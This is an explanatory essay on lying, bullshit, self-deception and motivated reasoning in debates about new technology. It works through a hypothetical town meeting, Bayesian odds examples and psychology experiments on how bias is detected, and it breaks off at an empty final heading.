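# Motivated reasoning and sincere disagreement in public debates about new technology

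## Lying, motivated belief and honest disagreement

People engage in motivated reasoning when they handle evidence in a way that favours the conclusion they want, usually without noticing. Psychologists study it in experiments, but people also accuse each other of it. In public debates about new technology, from leaded petrol and genetically modified food to social media and artificial intelligence, opponents are accused of lying, taking money, panicking or protecting an interest, and they make similar accusations against the technology's defenders. These are different charges. Lying means saying something you don't believe, so people who have fooled themselves aren't lying. A person with money at stake may be candid about it, and may also be right. Some of the accused sincerely disagree, meaning that they have looked at the evidence and come to a different view.

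### Five speakers at a town meeting

Suppose a company wants to build a data centre on the edge of a small town. The centre would be a large building full of computers, which may need a lot of water for cooling. At a public meeting held by the council, five residents speak against the plan. Their most common claim is that the cooling system will lower the water in the town's wells.

Cole says the wells will drop, but he has read the water survey and thinks they are safe. A landowner who wants the company to buy a different site is paying him to speak.

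Dana also says the water level in the wells will drop. Then she says the noise will upset the cattle, and when that gets no applause, she moves on to the power lines. She hasn't looked into any of these claims and doesn't mind whether they're true, as long as they help her win the vote.

Martin farms the next field and has hated the project since he saw the plans. He has looked at two studies. He accepted the one that predicted a drop in well water levels after reading its summary. He went through the other twice, looking for mistakes, and found one. He is now certain that the water levels will drop, so he isn't lying when he says they will.

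Helen says she has no idea about the wells. She has a mortgage on a house three hundred metres from the proposed fence, and she expects the house to lose value.

Iris rather hoped the data centre would go ahead, because her son needed work. She read both of Martin's studies with equal care, questioned the council's water engineer, and concluded that the water level in the wells would probably fall.

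Two questions sort these people out. Does the speaker believe the claim? And did evidence or desire produce the belief?

| Speaker | Believes the claim? | What produced the belief? | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cole | No | There is no belief | A fee, which he hides |
| Dana | Has no view | There is no belief | Winning, which she hides |
| Martin | Yes | Mostly desire | His farm and his view |
| Helen | Yes, about her house | Evidence, as far as anyone can tell | Her house, which she declares |
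| Iris | Yes | Evidence | Her son's job, which points the other way |

An interest is whatever a person stands to gain or lose from the outcome. It has its own column because knowing a person's interest doesn't settle either question. For example, Helen has a large interest and hides nothing, while Iris reached a conclusion that went against her interest.

Most beliefs owe something to both evidence and desire, so the influence of desire is a matter of degree. A rough test is whether Martin would still expect the wells to fall if he had seen the same two studies but wanted the data centre built. If he would instead have accepted the reassuring study and looked for flaws in the other, his belief comes mainly from desire. Nobody in the hall can observe what he would have done. Cole, Dana, Martin and Iris all say the same sentence about the wells, and how to tell them apart needs separate treatment.

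### What a sincere speaker has to believe

Sincerity is saying what one believes, whether or not the belief is well founded. This definition is easy to apply to a single statement, but people at public meetings give arguments, which have several parts. In *Sincere and Insincere Arguing*, Dalla Rosa and Mancini (2024) adopt a list of conditions from the argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst. To argue sincerely, a person must believe the conclusion, believe the premises, and believe that the premises support the conclusion. Cole does not meet the first two conditions.

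It is more common for people to be only partly dishonest. Suppose a lawyer had told Helen that the council could refuse the permit only on grounds of water supply, and she had then made a speech about wells. She would have sincerely believed that the council should refuse the permit, but her argument would have been dishonest because she did not believe the reason she gave.

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst treat an insincere argument as an attempt at manipulation. Dalla Rosa and Mancini want to call it an argument as well, and borrow a point the philosopher John Searle made about promises. An insincere promise is still a promise, because the speaker takes on responsibility for having the intention to keep it. In the same way, Cole takes on responsibility for believing what he tells the council. The councillors can ask him for his figures and hold him to them without first finding out what he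 really thinks.

### Five meanings of "bad faith"

The usual name for what Cole is doing is bad faith, but people give that name to at least five things.

The plainest form of bad faith is deception about what one believes. *“Bad faith” means intentionally misrepresenting your beliefs*, an essay from the online rationalist community, whose members write about how to reason well, argues that this is the term's ordinary meaning and that it also covers misrepresenting one's intentions. It cites dictionaries and stock examples, such as a prosecutor who argues a position he knows to be false. By this definition, an honest mistake is never bad faith, however biased the thinking behind it.

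People can conceal an aim without saying anything false about the facts. The standard example is a company representative who negotiates with a union with no intention of compromising. Cole would be another example if he actually believed the wells would fall and kept quiet about his fee. Good faith does not require people to put the pursuit of truth first. Nobody expects that of a union or an employer, who each openly want a good deal. People acting in good faith can have their own goals, but there are limits on how they may pursue them. By that standard Helen is in good faith, although she came to protect her money.

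Dana is indifferent to the truth. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the standard description of this attitude in *On Bullshit* (2005). A liar has to keep track of the truth to steer people away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether her statements are true and hides this indifference. Some of her statements may turn out to be true by luck. Frankfurt wrote that the trouble with bullshit is "not that it is false but that it is phony". Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, call the attitude "alethic indifference", from the Greek word for truth.

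Gascón (2021), in *Argumentative Bullshit*, extends the idea from statements to arguments: a person gives reasons without caring whether they support the claim. His main example is a real hearing on a mask mandate in Palm Beach County, Florida, in June 2020. One resident said she went without a mask for the same reason she went without underwear, because "things gotta breathe". Gascón's test is whether a serious counterargument would feel out of place. Homer Simpson, who concludes from the absence of bears that the town's bear patrol is working, reasons terribly but means it, so his daughter's objection is relevant. But it would be absurd to explain to the Florida speaker that people breathe through the nose and mouth. The test relies heavily on the listener's judgment, and a listener who already despises a speaker will easily take an argument for bullshit. Gascón allows that the speakers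 may have been serious in opposing masks. As with Helen's imaginary speech about wells, people can give insincere reasons for a conclusion they sincerely hold.

People also accuse opponents of "bad faith" when no argument will change their minds. Commenters on *"Bad faith" means intentionally misrepresenting your beliefs* concluded that this is fair if the opponent has in some way pretended to be open to persuasion, much like a negotiator who pretends to be open to compromise. Someone who announces that nothing will change her mind may be tiresome to argue with, but she hasn't deceived anyone. Being hard to persuade isn't always a fault either, since Iris has earned some of her confidence by reading.

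The last meaning of bad faith comes from existentialist philosophy. In Sartre's *Being and Nothingness* (1943), it is roughly self-deception. Hazel Barnes, the book's English translator, describes a mind that wants the privileges of freedom without the responsibility, and so pretends that its character is already fixed. A farmer who says "I'm a farmer, people like me can't support a thing like that" is treating a choice as a fact about himself. Unlike Cole, who is hiding something from the council, this farmer is hiding something from himself.

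It helps to define bad faith narrowly, as arguing while hiding one's real aim or belief, or with no regard for whether what one says is true. This definition covers Cole and Dana but excludes Helen, Iris and, more contentiously, Martin.

### Why motivated reasoners are usually sincere

Motivated reasoning, when it works, produces beliefs the person actually holds, so most motivated reasoners say what they think. Critics often talk as if the convenience of Martin's belief showed that he doesn't hold it, when it is closer to a reason to think he does.

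Philosophers used to find this puzzling, because they modelled self-deception on one person lying to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes two paradoxes that result from this model. If Martin is both the liar and the victim, he has to believe that the wells are safe and that they aren't. He also has to carry out a plan to trick himself without being aware of it. Some philosophers respond by treating the mind as divided into parts, or by treating self-deception as a process that takes time, so that the deceiver has forgotten the trick by the time it works.

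Others think self-deception needs no plan, and Alfred Mele has worked out this view most fully. For Mele, a person enters self-deception when he acquires a false belief because a motive biased how he treated the data, even though the data he had favoured the opposite. Mele later added that the person is aware of a real chance that he is wrong, and believes he reached his view by thinking critically. None of these conditions requires an intention to deceive or secret knowledge of the truth. The encyclopedia's example is a mother, Allison, who misreads the signs of her daughter's learning difficulties because she badly wants her daughter to have none.

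Mele also argues that wishes affect reasoning because people test ideas in a way that guards against whichever mistake would be worst for them. For Martin, wrongly accepting that the wells are safe would be much worse than wrongly believing that they are in danger, because he would lose his best objection to a project he hates. So he asks for more proof of safety than of danger, and this feels to him like being careful.

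Under Mele's conditions, Martin is self-deceived only if the wells are in fact safe and his evidence supported that conclusion. If the wells fall, he was right, but for reasons that had little to do with why he believed it, and the term "motivated reasoning" applies in both cases.

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) sets out the argument in full. A conscious liar gives himself away through small cues, has to keep two versions of events apart in his mind, and faces punishment if caught. A person who believes the false version shows fewer cues, has less to keep track of, and can plead an honest mistake. He can also show more confidence than the facts warrant, which brings social rewards.

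Direct evidence came late, partly because Trivers is a theorist and did not test the idea until he met von Hippel. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* describes a study that followed almost 1,000 Australian high school boys for two years. Boys who overrated their athletic ability became more popular over time, though they did no better at sport. Boys who overrated their intelligence did not become more popular as a result. The athletic result fits the idea that false confidence can bring social benefits, but the study falls well short of showing that self-deception evolved to fool people. On a rival view, self-deception is a by-product of other features of the human mind and has no function of its own.

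If Trivers is even partly right, Martin is a more dangerous witness than Cole, because his voice doesn't waver, he volunteers details, and he will still be saying the same thing in ten years without being paid to.

### Davis's case that the label says little

Zack Davis, a writer in the same rationalist community, starts from this evolutionary picture in *Assume Bad Faith* (2023), which defines bad faith as the case in which a person's apparent reasons are not the real ones. By this definition, a soldier who fires openly and in uniform acts in good faith, but one who waves a white flag first does not. Davis argues that hidden motives of this kind are everywhere, since people come up with reasons why others should do what suits them and don't admit it. If everyone has hidden motives, accusing one person of having them conveys almost nothing, and consistently expelling people for them would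 mean expelling everyone.

In *The deceptive allure of crying 'bad faith'*, a columnist for The Week took nearly the opposite view, suggesting that readers can presume people mean what they publish. Martin shows that the two positions are less opposed than they look, because he means every word and also has a motive for saying it.

Davis bases the claim that angles are the norm on how most disagreements unfold. If I think a concert is on Thursday and you have just checked the website and say Friday, I switch to Friday immediately. If two equally good students get different answers to a physics problem, each should be about equally confident in both answers until they find the mistake. People who both want only the right answer converge fast. But arguments that people care about drag on, with everyone attached to their own answer, so Davis infers that something besides wanting the right answer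 is usually involved.

What looks like a factual disagreement is often a conflict over something else. Davis imagines a factory owner who wants to build on wetlands and an environmentalist who wants to stop him. The regulator has a duty to protect birds but not wetlands, so the two fight over whether a gas from the factory makes birds sad, a question neither would otherwise have raised. The regulator's rules cause much of the problem, because whoever concedes the point about birds loses the case, which gives both a reason not to be candid. Many real planning and safety hearings restrict the permitted objections in the same way, and such rules tend to produce speeches like Helen's imaginary one about wells.

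Davis answers the objection that honest bias isn't bad faith by saying that a listener has little reason to care about the difference. If an apple is green and you tell me it is red, I end up with a false belief whether you lied or were wearing tinted glasses. In both cases the colour you report doesn't depend on the colour of the apple. Davis's *Disagreement Comes From the Dark World* (2026) goes further and calls a disagreement dishonest whenever someone behaves as if they had a goal other than the truth. "Mere" bias is enough, even if no one is consciously lying. The paper compares this to a barometer whose labels may be wrong, which you would judge by how its readings relate to the pressure rather than by whether it means well.

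Participants in a debate should usually answer the argument and leave motives alone. When that fails, they should name a specific motive, because the other person can confirm or rebut it, whereas someone accused only of "bad faith" can do little but protest their innocence.

### Where liars and biased believers part

The advice is good, but the claim that the difference between lying and bias hardly matters is weaker, mainly because of a point Davis grants in *Assume Bad Faith*. A biased person will often back down when he meets a strong enough counterargument, while a conscious liar keeps lying, and tells further lies to protect the first, until someone catches him in front of people with power over him.

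That concession covers the situation in which people most want to know the difference. Anyone at the town meeting who is thinking of spending an evening going through the dismissed study with Martin needs to know whether there is any point. There may be with Martin, but there would be none with Cole, because the study was never the reason for what he said. Someone could still argue with Cole for the benefit of the audience, but that calls for different arguments.

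The difference also affects what to believe when there is no chance to argue. If Martin says he measured his own well on Tuesday and the water stood at twelve metres, his neighbours can probably rely on it, because his wishes distort how he weighs studies but are less likely to distort a reading from a tape measure. If Cole said the same thing, his word would give them no reason to believe it.

A commenter on *Disagreement Comes From the Dark World* distinguished three kinds of biased people: those who admit an error and trust that sort of hunch less in future, those who admit it but soon return to their old view, and those who change the subject or fly into a rage. Only the first kind is much like an honest inquirer, and the third is hard to tell from a liar in practice.

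Another problem with Davis's inference from long disagreements to hidden motives is that it relies on a theorem the mathematician Robert Aumann published in 1976. Roughly, if two ideal reasoners start from the same prior probabilities, and each one's current estimate is common knowledge between them, the estimates must be equal. Real people don't start from the same priors, as one reviewer of Davis's 2023 essay pointed out. Readers of the 2026 essay added more ordinary obstacles, such as that people haven't shared all their evidence, can't share it because some of it is secret, or think their time is better spent on other things. The theorem also doesn't show that people with limited time and reasoning ability can reach the agreement it proves for ideal reasoners. A disagreement that lasts for years is some evidence of hidden motives, but it is also roughly what one would expect from honest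 people with different experience and little time.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Davis's barometer suggests a way to make this exact. How far should a listener move on hearing a speaker say that the wells will fall? Bayes' rule, the standard result in probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the answer. Its simplest form uses odds. A probability of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4: one chance that the claim is true for every four that it is false. The rule is

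odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

or, for a claim H and a piece of evidence E,

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The listener's prior odds express how probable the listener thinks the claim is before seeing a piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

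Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the wells will fall. The evidence is a resident standing up and saying that they will.

Suppose Iris, who is careful but fallible, has an 80 percent chance of making the claim if it is true and a 20 percent chance of making it if it is false. Her likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. Multiplying the listener's starting odds of 1 to 4 by this ratio gives even odds, so the listener should now think the claim is 50 percent likely to be true.

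Martin would make the claim 90 percent of the time if it were true and 60 percent of the time if it were false, because he leans that way. The ratio of these is 1.5, so his word alone raises the odds that the claim is true from 1:4 to 1.5:4, or a probability of about 27 percent.

Cole would make the claim whether or not it was true, because the landowner is paying him to. His likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so his speech is not evidence for or against the claim, and the listener's estimate of the probability that it is true stays at 20 percent.

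These ratios can also describe Davis's apple. If Martin's wish were so strong that he would have said the same thing whatever the studies showed, his ratio would also be 1, and he and Cole would be interchangeable for this listener on this evening. The ratios can describe the reply to Davis too. If someone shows Martin the flaw in his favourite study, what he says next may depend more on the wells than his earlier claims did, while Cole's ratio stays at 1 however long anyone talks to him.

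A second listener has seen wells fail in another town and starts at 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1. She gives Iris's testimony the same likelihood ratio of 4, so her odds become 16 to 1, or about 94 percent, while the first listener is at 50. Both applied the rule correctly to the same evidence, and neither wants a particular answer or is paid to reach one, yet they leave the hall 44 points apart. Two more independent witnesses as good as Iris would bring the first listener up to 94 percent, but by then the second would be above 99.

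## Motivated reasoning and how experiments detect it

Two unbiased listeners left the hall 44 points apart, so to demonstrate motivated reasoning, a psychologist has to find behaviour that a difference in priors can't explain. This is hard, and many well-known experiments don't manage it, including the classic one on a new technology.

### How a wish gets into a judgement

Most later work on motivated reasoning starts from the account that the psychologist Ziva Kunda gave in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She was responding to critics who had argued in the 1970s that every experiment on the subject could be explained without motives. For example, students who take credit for a good mark and blame the exam for a bad one may be flattering themselves, or they may simply expect to do well because they usually do. Kunda thought the dispute had lasted so long because researchers had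 neglected to work out how a wish could change a conclusion.

Her explanation begins with two kinds of motive. An accuracy motive is the wish to be right, whatever the answer is, and a directional motive is the wish to reach a particular conclusion. People with an accuracy motive use the memories, rules and methods of checking they think best, while people with a directional motive use the ones most likely to give the answer they want. In one experiment, for example, people who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions. But trying to be accurate doesn't always help. In another experiment, people who expected to justify their judgements let irrelevant details sway their predictions more, apparently because they were thinking harder about everything in front of them.

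People with a directional motive can't believe whatever they like. Kunda proposed that they try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and accept the conclusion only if they can. A student who wants to believe she will do well may remember more of her successes than her failures, and come up with reasons why her personality suits academic work. Everything she remembers may be true, but she doesn't notice that she would have remembered other things if she had wanted the opposite answer. Psychologists call this the "illusion of objectivity". It would explain why Martin is sure he has been fair. But his need for a persuasive case also limits what he can believe. If the company switched to a cooling system that took no water from the ground, he would probably have to stop arguing about the wells and find another objection.

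People's wishes can influence several stages of their reasoning, and Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) reviewed the evidence for each in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*. When searching for information, people tend to choose material that agrees with them. The size of this preference varies a lot between studies, partly because people also pay attention to the other side's material in order to understand it or explain it away. People also remember welcome information slightly better on average, but anyone who plans to rebut an argument has to remember it. If both seeking out and avoiding unwelcome information can count as motivated reasoning, neither is much use as a test for it.

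The evidence is clearest for scrutiny. People rate a study or an argument as stronger when they like its conclusion. They may accept a welcome study quickly and search an unwelcome one for mistakes, as Martin did. They may also change the standard they use. A supporter of driverless cars can compare their crashes with those of human drivers, while an opponent compares them with no crashes at all, and each can defend the comparison. People can also change their standard for sources, deciding whether someone is a real expert only after hearing their conclusion.

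### The nanotechnology experiment

Nanotechnology, which means making things at the scale of atoms and molecules, was a good subject for an experiment in late 2006 because few Americans had an opinion about it to defend. Fifty-three percent had heard nothing about it, and another 28 percent had heard just a little. People who knew about it liked it, so some researchers expected the public to warm to it as information spread. In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008), Kahan, Braman and colleagues tested this prediction against the idea that people would divide according to their values. The final version appeared in a scientific journal as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009).

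The researchers gave about 1,850 American adults a short neutral description of nanotechnology. About 350 of them also read one paragraph on its possible benefits, such as cheaper energy and new treatments for disease, and another on its possible risks, such as particles that might be harmful to breathe in. Everyone then rated whether the benefits or the risks would be greater, on a scale from 1 to 4 where higher numbers favour the benefits. The researchers compared separate groups because people who answer the same question before and after reading something may change their answer just to seem open-minded.

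Thirty questions measured each person's values on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian. Kahan and his co-workers expected hierarchical individualists to play down the risks, because admitting them would justify restrictions on markets and challenge people in authority. They expected egalitarian communitarians, who tend to associate industry with inequality and selfishness, to take the risks more seriously.

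| Group | Average without the paragraphs | Average with them |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

The information had almost no effect on the overall average, but it moved these two groups in opposite directions. The egalitarian communitarians were slightly more favourable than the other group without the information, by 0.08 points, and less favourable with it, by 0.24 points.

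The experiment also cast doubt on the idea that learning about nanotechnology makes people approve of it. Among people who had read only the description, 81 percent of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47 percent of the rest. But the familiar group also worried less about mad cow disease, private gun ownership and genetically modified food. Learning about nanotechnology can't plausibly have reduced those worries, so Kahan and colleagues concluded that something else, such as individualist values, made people both less worried about risk and more curious about nanotechnology.

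The movements are small for a scale of this length. The group that read the paragraphs averaged fewer than ninety people for each of the four combinations of values. The difference between the two groups in the table was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level only on a one-tailed test, which is more lenient because it looks for an effect in only one direction.

Even if the result is solid, it doesn't show that readers' wishes caused it. Readers who believe that industry has often hidden dangers from the public have an honest reason to give the paragraph on risks more weight, and those who remember false alarms have an honest reason to give it less. Their views on nanotechnology would move apart even if neither group wanted a particular conclusion to be true.

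In 2017 Kahan and three co-authors published a related result, which they named "motivated numeracy". They showed people a table of made-up results that is easy to misread without comparing proportions. When the table described a skin cream, people who were good with numbers were better at reading it correctly. When it described a ban on carrying concealed handguns, being good with numbers helped mainly when the correct answer suited the person's politics. This seemed to mean that clever people use their cleverness to protect their opinions.

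Other researchers have had trouble replicating the effect. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists several failures. One is *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), whose researchers published their analysis plan before they began. Another is a modified version about immigration policy, which Connor, Sullivan and colleagues ran with 746 people in Western Europe. A 2023 study by Stagnaro and colleagues tried to address concerns about earlier attempts and also did not find the effect. Not every failure is a fair test. *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post for Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, asked whether an early one by Ballarini and Sloman was, as they had been testing a way to reduce bias. Still, the claim that skill with numbers makes bias worse is now too uncertain to rely on. These studies did not repeat the nanotechnology experiment,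 whose main weakness is that honest differences could have produced the same result.

### Why a wish can look like a prior

Researchers call this observational equivalence: two explanations, here bias and an honest difference in priors, predict the same behaviour. A little algebra shows how complete the match can be. Taking logarithms of Bayes' rule turns its multiplication into addition:

log odds after = log odds before + log likelihood ratio

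With logarithms to base 2, adding one unit doubles the odds. Even odds are 0, odds of 2 to 1 are +1, and odds of 1 to 4 are −2.

Let *a* be a person's log odds before the evidence and *b* the log likelihood ratio of the evidence. Suppose the person wants the claim to be true, and this wish adds *m* units in its favour. Compare this person with an honest reasoner who has no such wish but whose prior is higher by *m*:

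motivated reasoner: *a* + *b* + *m*

honest reasoner: (*a* + *m*) + *b*

The two totals are always equal.

Suppose that Martin would initially put the chance of the wells dropping at 20 percent if he didn't care about the data centre. His dislike of the project adds two units. His neighbour Ruth has no feelings about the project, but she starts at 50 percent because she used to live in a town where the wells failed. They both read a study that predicts a drop, with a likelihood ratio of 2, and then a reassuring study with a ratio of 1/4.

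| Step | Martin | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Log odds at the start | −2 (20 percent) | 0 (50 percent) |
| Effect of the wish | +2 | None |
| Effect of the study predicting a drop | +1 | +1 |
| Belief after that study | +1 (67 percent) | +1 (67 percent) |
| Effect of the reassuring study | −2 | −2 |
| Belief after both studies | −1 (33 percent) | −1 (33 percent) |

Asking Martin and Ruth for their priors in advance wouldn't help. Martin hated the project before he read anything, so he would have said 50 percent, just like Ruth. Little and Nunnari (2025) accept in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* that almost no experiment could detect a motive that affects only the starting point. They add that such a motive does less harm in the long run, because people with different starting points come to agree as evidence builds up.

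A wish that acts on every new piece of evidence is more harmful. Suppose Martin and Ruth are both at 67 percent, and six more reassuring studies come out, each with a likelihood ratio of 1/2. Each study halves Ruth's odds, so she ends at about 3 percent. If Martin's wish doubles his odds each time, it cancels every study, and he stays at 67 percent however many such studies come out.

Staying at 67 percent does not prove that his reasoning is motivated. A third neighbour might believe that the company's consultants wrote all six studies and would have reported good news whatever they found. She would give each study a likelihood ratio of 1 and also stay at 67 percent. She may be wrong about the consultants, but she reasons correctly from that belief. Motivated reasoning can therefore look like a difference in trust as well as a difference in priors.

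### Two common designs that don't separate them

Psychologists have mostly relied on two kinds of experiment to show that politics biases reasoning. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that both often fail to show this.

In one design, called outcome switching, the experimenter describes the same study to everyone but changes its result. For example, one group might read that mice fell ill after breathing in nanoparticles, and another that the mice stayed healthy. If supporters of nanotechnology think worse of the methods when the mice fall ill, this looks like bias, since the methods are identical. But a surprising result is also a good reason to suspect a mistake. If your bathroom scales showed that you had lost ten kilos overnight, you would doubt them even if you wanted to lose weight.

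The other design uses party cues. Everyone reads the same information, but some people are told that their own party endorses it and others that the opposing party does. The cue changes whether people want to believe the information. If they sincerely believe that their own side is right more often, it also gives them a reason to consider the information more or less reliable.

In both designs, the experimenter assigns people to groups at random. This can show that motive affected people's answers only if the groups differ in nothing else that could affect those answers, a condition statisticians call excludability. Here the experimenter changed both motive and evidence, so nobody can tell which of them changed the answers.

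Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, reach a similar conclusion about research on climate change opinion. They explain how honest reasoning could also produce each kind of behaviour that researchers usually treat as a sign of bias. People who read only sources that agree with them may be avoiding bad news or reading the sources they trust. People who dismiss a scientific report may be protecting a belief, or they may already have had little confidence in those scientists.

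Even moving in the opposite direction to a message can make sense. If someone hears an opponent advising the opponent's own supporters, and thinks the opponent is well informed but wants different things, they have some reason to do the opposite.

In one experiment that Druckman and McGrath discuss, a message about the scientific consensus on climate change increased belief in human-caused warming among Democrats and among Republicans who knew little about the subject. It didn't change the beliefs of well-informed Republicans. They may have been resisting a conclusion they disliked, or they may have already decided that climate scientists weren't reliable. A campaigner who wants to persuade them needs to know which, because a source they find credible will remedy distrust but do little to persuade people who don't want the conclusion.

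Wanting to be right doesn't guarantee a true belief. People become more convinced of global warming on unusually warm days, and a video promoting a climate conspiracy theory shifted the views of both liberals and conservatives. Druckman and McGrath think researchers have little clear evidence of how common directional reasoning about climate change is.

One response is to measure beliefs and wishes separately. In a 2024 study that Hutmacher and colleagues describe, Celniker and Ditto asked people whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. The participants then judged the methods of a fictitious study of the policy, some without knowing its result. Both prior beliefs and wishes affected the ratings. A sceptic can still reply that people's wishes may shape their beliefs about whether a policy works, or the reverse.

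### A message that should change nothing

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) tested for motivated reasoning in a way that rules out prior beliefs as an explanation. His main analysis covers about 900 Americans who preferred one of the two main parties. One question told participants that the murder rate was 54 per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked them what it was in 2016, at the end of his presidency.

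Participants first guessed a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. Thaler's payment rule rewarded them for giving this number, the median of their beliefs. They then received a message that the true answer was above or below their guess. The message came from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong, but participants didn't know which one had sent it. They had to estimate the chance that it was True News, and they earned more for better estimates.

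The message gives an unbiased person no help with this. Suppose it reads "greater than". True News sends that message if the answer is above the guess, and the participant has just said that the chance of this is one half. Fake News sends it if the answer is below the guess, which also has a chance of one half. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and its logarithm is 0:

log odds of True News after = log odds before + 0 + *m*

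Someone who thinks murders rose sharply might guess 80, and someone who thinks they fell might guess 45. Each person gets a message about their own guess, so the difference in their priors no longer matters. If they trust the message more when it matches what their party would like to hear, the most likely reason is motivated reasoning.

On average, participants thought messages favouring their own party were 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages favouring the other party. Their trust in messages about neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell between the two. The partisan gap appeared on eight of the nine political topics, which included climate change and gun laws, and was larger for stronger partisans. Thaler found the same pattern with new participants a year later.

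The participants also trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News on the political topics. People tend to err toward what they wish were true, so they welcome a false message that encourages the error more than a true one that corrects it.

The design depends on people reporting their medians accurately. Someone who writes 60 but privately thinks the answer is probably higher has a good reason to trust a "greater than" message. Thaler checked for this and found that it didn't explain the result.

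Motivated reasoning exists, but its average effect in this experiment is modest. If trust is centred on 50 percent, a 9-point gap means that trust is about 54.5 percent for welcome messages and 45.5 percent for unwelcome ones. The wish therefore raises or lowers the odds by a factor of about 1.2, whereas Iris's testimony about the wells multiplied them by 4. In the base-2 units of Martin's example, this effect is about a quarter of a unit, compared with two units for his wish.

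### Learning the side before or after the evidence

Few claims in public life come as a message about one's own median guess, so Little and Nunnari designed a test that works with ordinary political information. Bayes' rule in logarithms is a sum, so the order in which people receive evidence shouldn't change their final belief. Someone who reads an argument and then learns who supports it should end up with the same belief as someone who learns who supports it first. But a wish can only affect how people take in information they read after they have the wish. If the order makes a difference, something other than Bayes' rule is affecting their beliefs.

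In their first study, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans considered six real state ballot proposals, such as one to introduce ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Each proposal had supporters and opponents among politicians in both parties, so the researchers could show either two Democrats in favour and two Republicans against, or the reverse, without deceiving anyone. Participants also read a short argument for or against the proposal. The researchers randomised whether participants saw the politicians or the argument first.

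The results included patterns that people usually take for bias. Participants rated arguments about 10 points higher out of 100 when they agreed with the participants' earlier opinion. An endorsement from their own party rather than the other party raised their support by about 12 points, more than twice the effect of an argument in favour. But endorsements had no more influence when they came first than when they came later. The estimated difference was slightly negative, and the data ruled out a positive one of more than about 1 point. Participants were also no better at remembering arguments that suited their party. They behaved as if they regarded their party's opinion as useful information.

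The second study replaced the endorsements with a writing task. Another 1,500 people were told they would write an argument about each of three proposals, with a bonus if the researchers found it more persuasive than someone else's. The researchers randomly assigned them to argue for or against. Everyone read four pieces of information, but some learned their side before reading and others afterwards.

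People who learned their side after reading still moved towards it. Those who argued for the proposal ended up about 7 points more likely to vote for it than those who argued against it. Biased reading can't explain this gap, because they didn't yet know their side when they read. Writing the argument may have persuaded them, or they may have wanted to look consistent. Among people who knew their side before reading, the gap was nearly 12 points. Both groups had the same information and did the same task, so the difference of almost 5 points between the two gaps is the evidence of motivated reasoning.

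The researchers recorded participants' beliefs after each piece of information. People who knew they would argue in favour became more favourable as they read, compared with people who saw a similar mix of information without knowing their side. Little and Nunnari estimate that this accounts for about half of the effect of order. People who knew their side in advance also used the information more selectively when they wrote. A memory test found no clear difference, so the bias seems to have come more from how they weighed the information than from what they forgot.

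The effect of an accuracy motive also depends on timing. Kunda describes experiments by Philip Tetlock in which people judged more carefully when told they would have to justify their views to others, but only if they were told before they saw the evidence.

Thaler found a bias in people who weren't arguing with anyone, while Little and Nunnari's first study did not, probably because the two used different material. Thaler asked about subjects the parties had fought over for years, and his messages gave participants no other information to judge by. Little and Nunnari's ballot proposals had no strong link to either party, and participants had real arguments to consider. Other research also finds more motivated reasoning when information is ambiguous. The null result therefore may not apply to subjects such as abortion, which Little and Nunnari left out because people already know where the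 parties stand.

### Debaters, and people who approve of their own bias

Writing a paragraph for a small bonus is very different from real advocacy. In a 2022 paper, Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele studied international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign experienced debaters to one side of a topical question. Debaters' factual beliefs moved towards the side they had to argue, and they became more confident in that side. The effects were smaller than in laboratory experiments, but they persisted after an hour of hearing the opposing arguments and when the researchers multiplied the reward for accurate answers by ten.

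That last result makes it less likely that the debaters were merely pretending to believe their side. Zhang and Rand (2025), whose work Little and Nunnari summarise, paid some people to pay attention to particular information without giving them a side to argue, and this had a similar effect on beliefs. It seems that people can argue themselves into a position largely by concentrating on the material that supports it.

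Kunda assumed that people don't notice this happening. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, found an exception. They asked people about factual claims, including whether God exists and whether genetically modified food is safe to eat. When people thought a belief was morally good, they sometimes held it and felt justified in holding it, even though they said they lacked evidence for it.

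In further experiments, the researchers gave participants a moral reason to favour a conclusion. Participants' reports of their own bias rose and fell with the bias they showed, and they approved of that bias. People usually see more bias in others than in themselves, but the difference disappeared for this kind of bias. For example, participants openly accepted asking for more proof of a claim when wrongly believing it would be morally risky.

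This resembles the way Martin guards against the mistake that would harm him most, except that these people know they are doing it and think it is right. Both sides of a technology dispute can reason like this. A parent might want far more evidence that a food additive is safe than that it is dangerous. A doctor might want far more evidence before believing a rumour that could frighten patients away from a vaccine. If you accuse either of them of a double standard, they may agree and explain why they apply it. Pointing out the bias corrects people who want to be impartial, but not those who have decided that impartiality would be wrong.

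### Advocates and the general public

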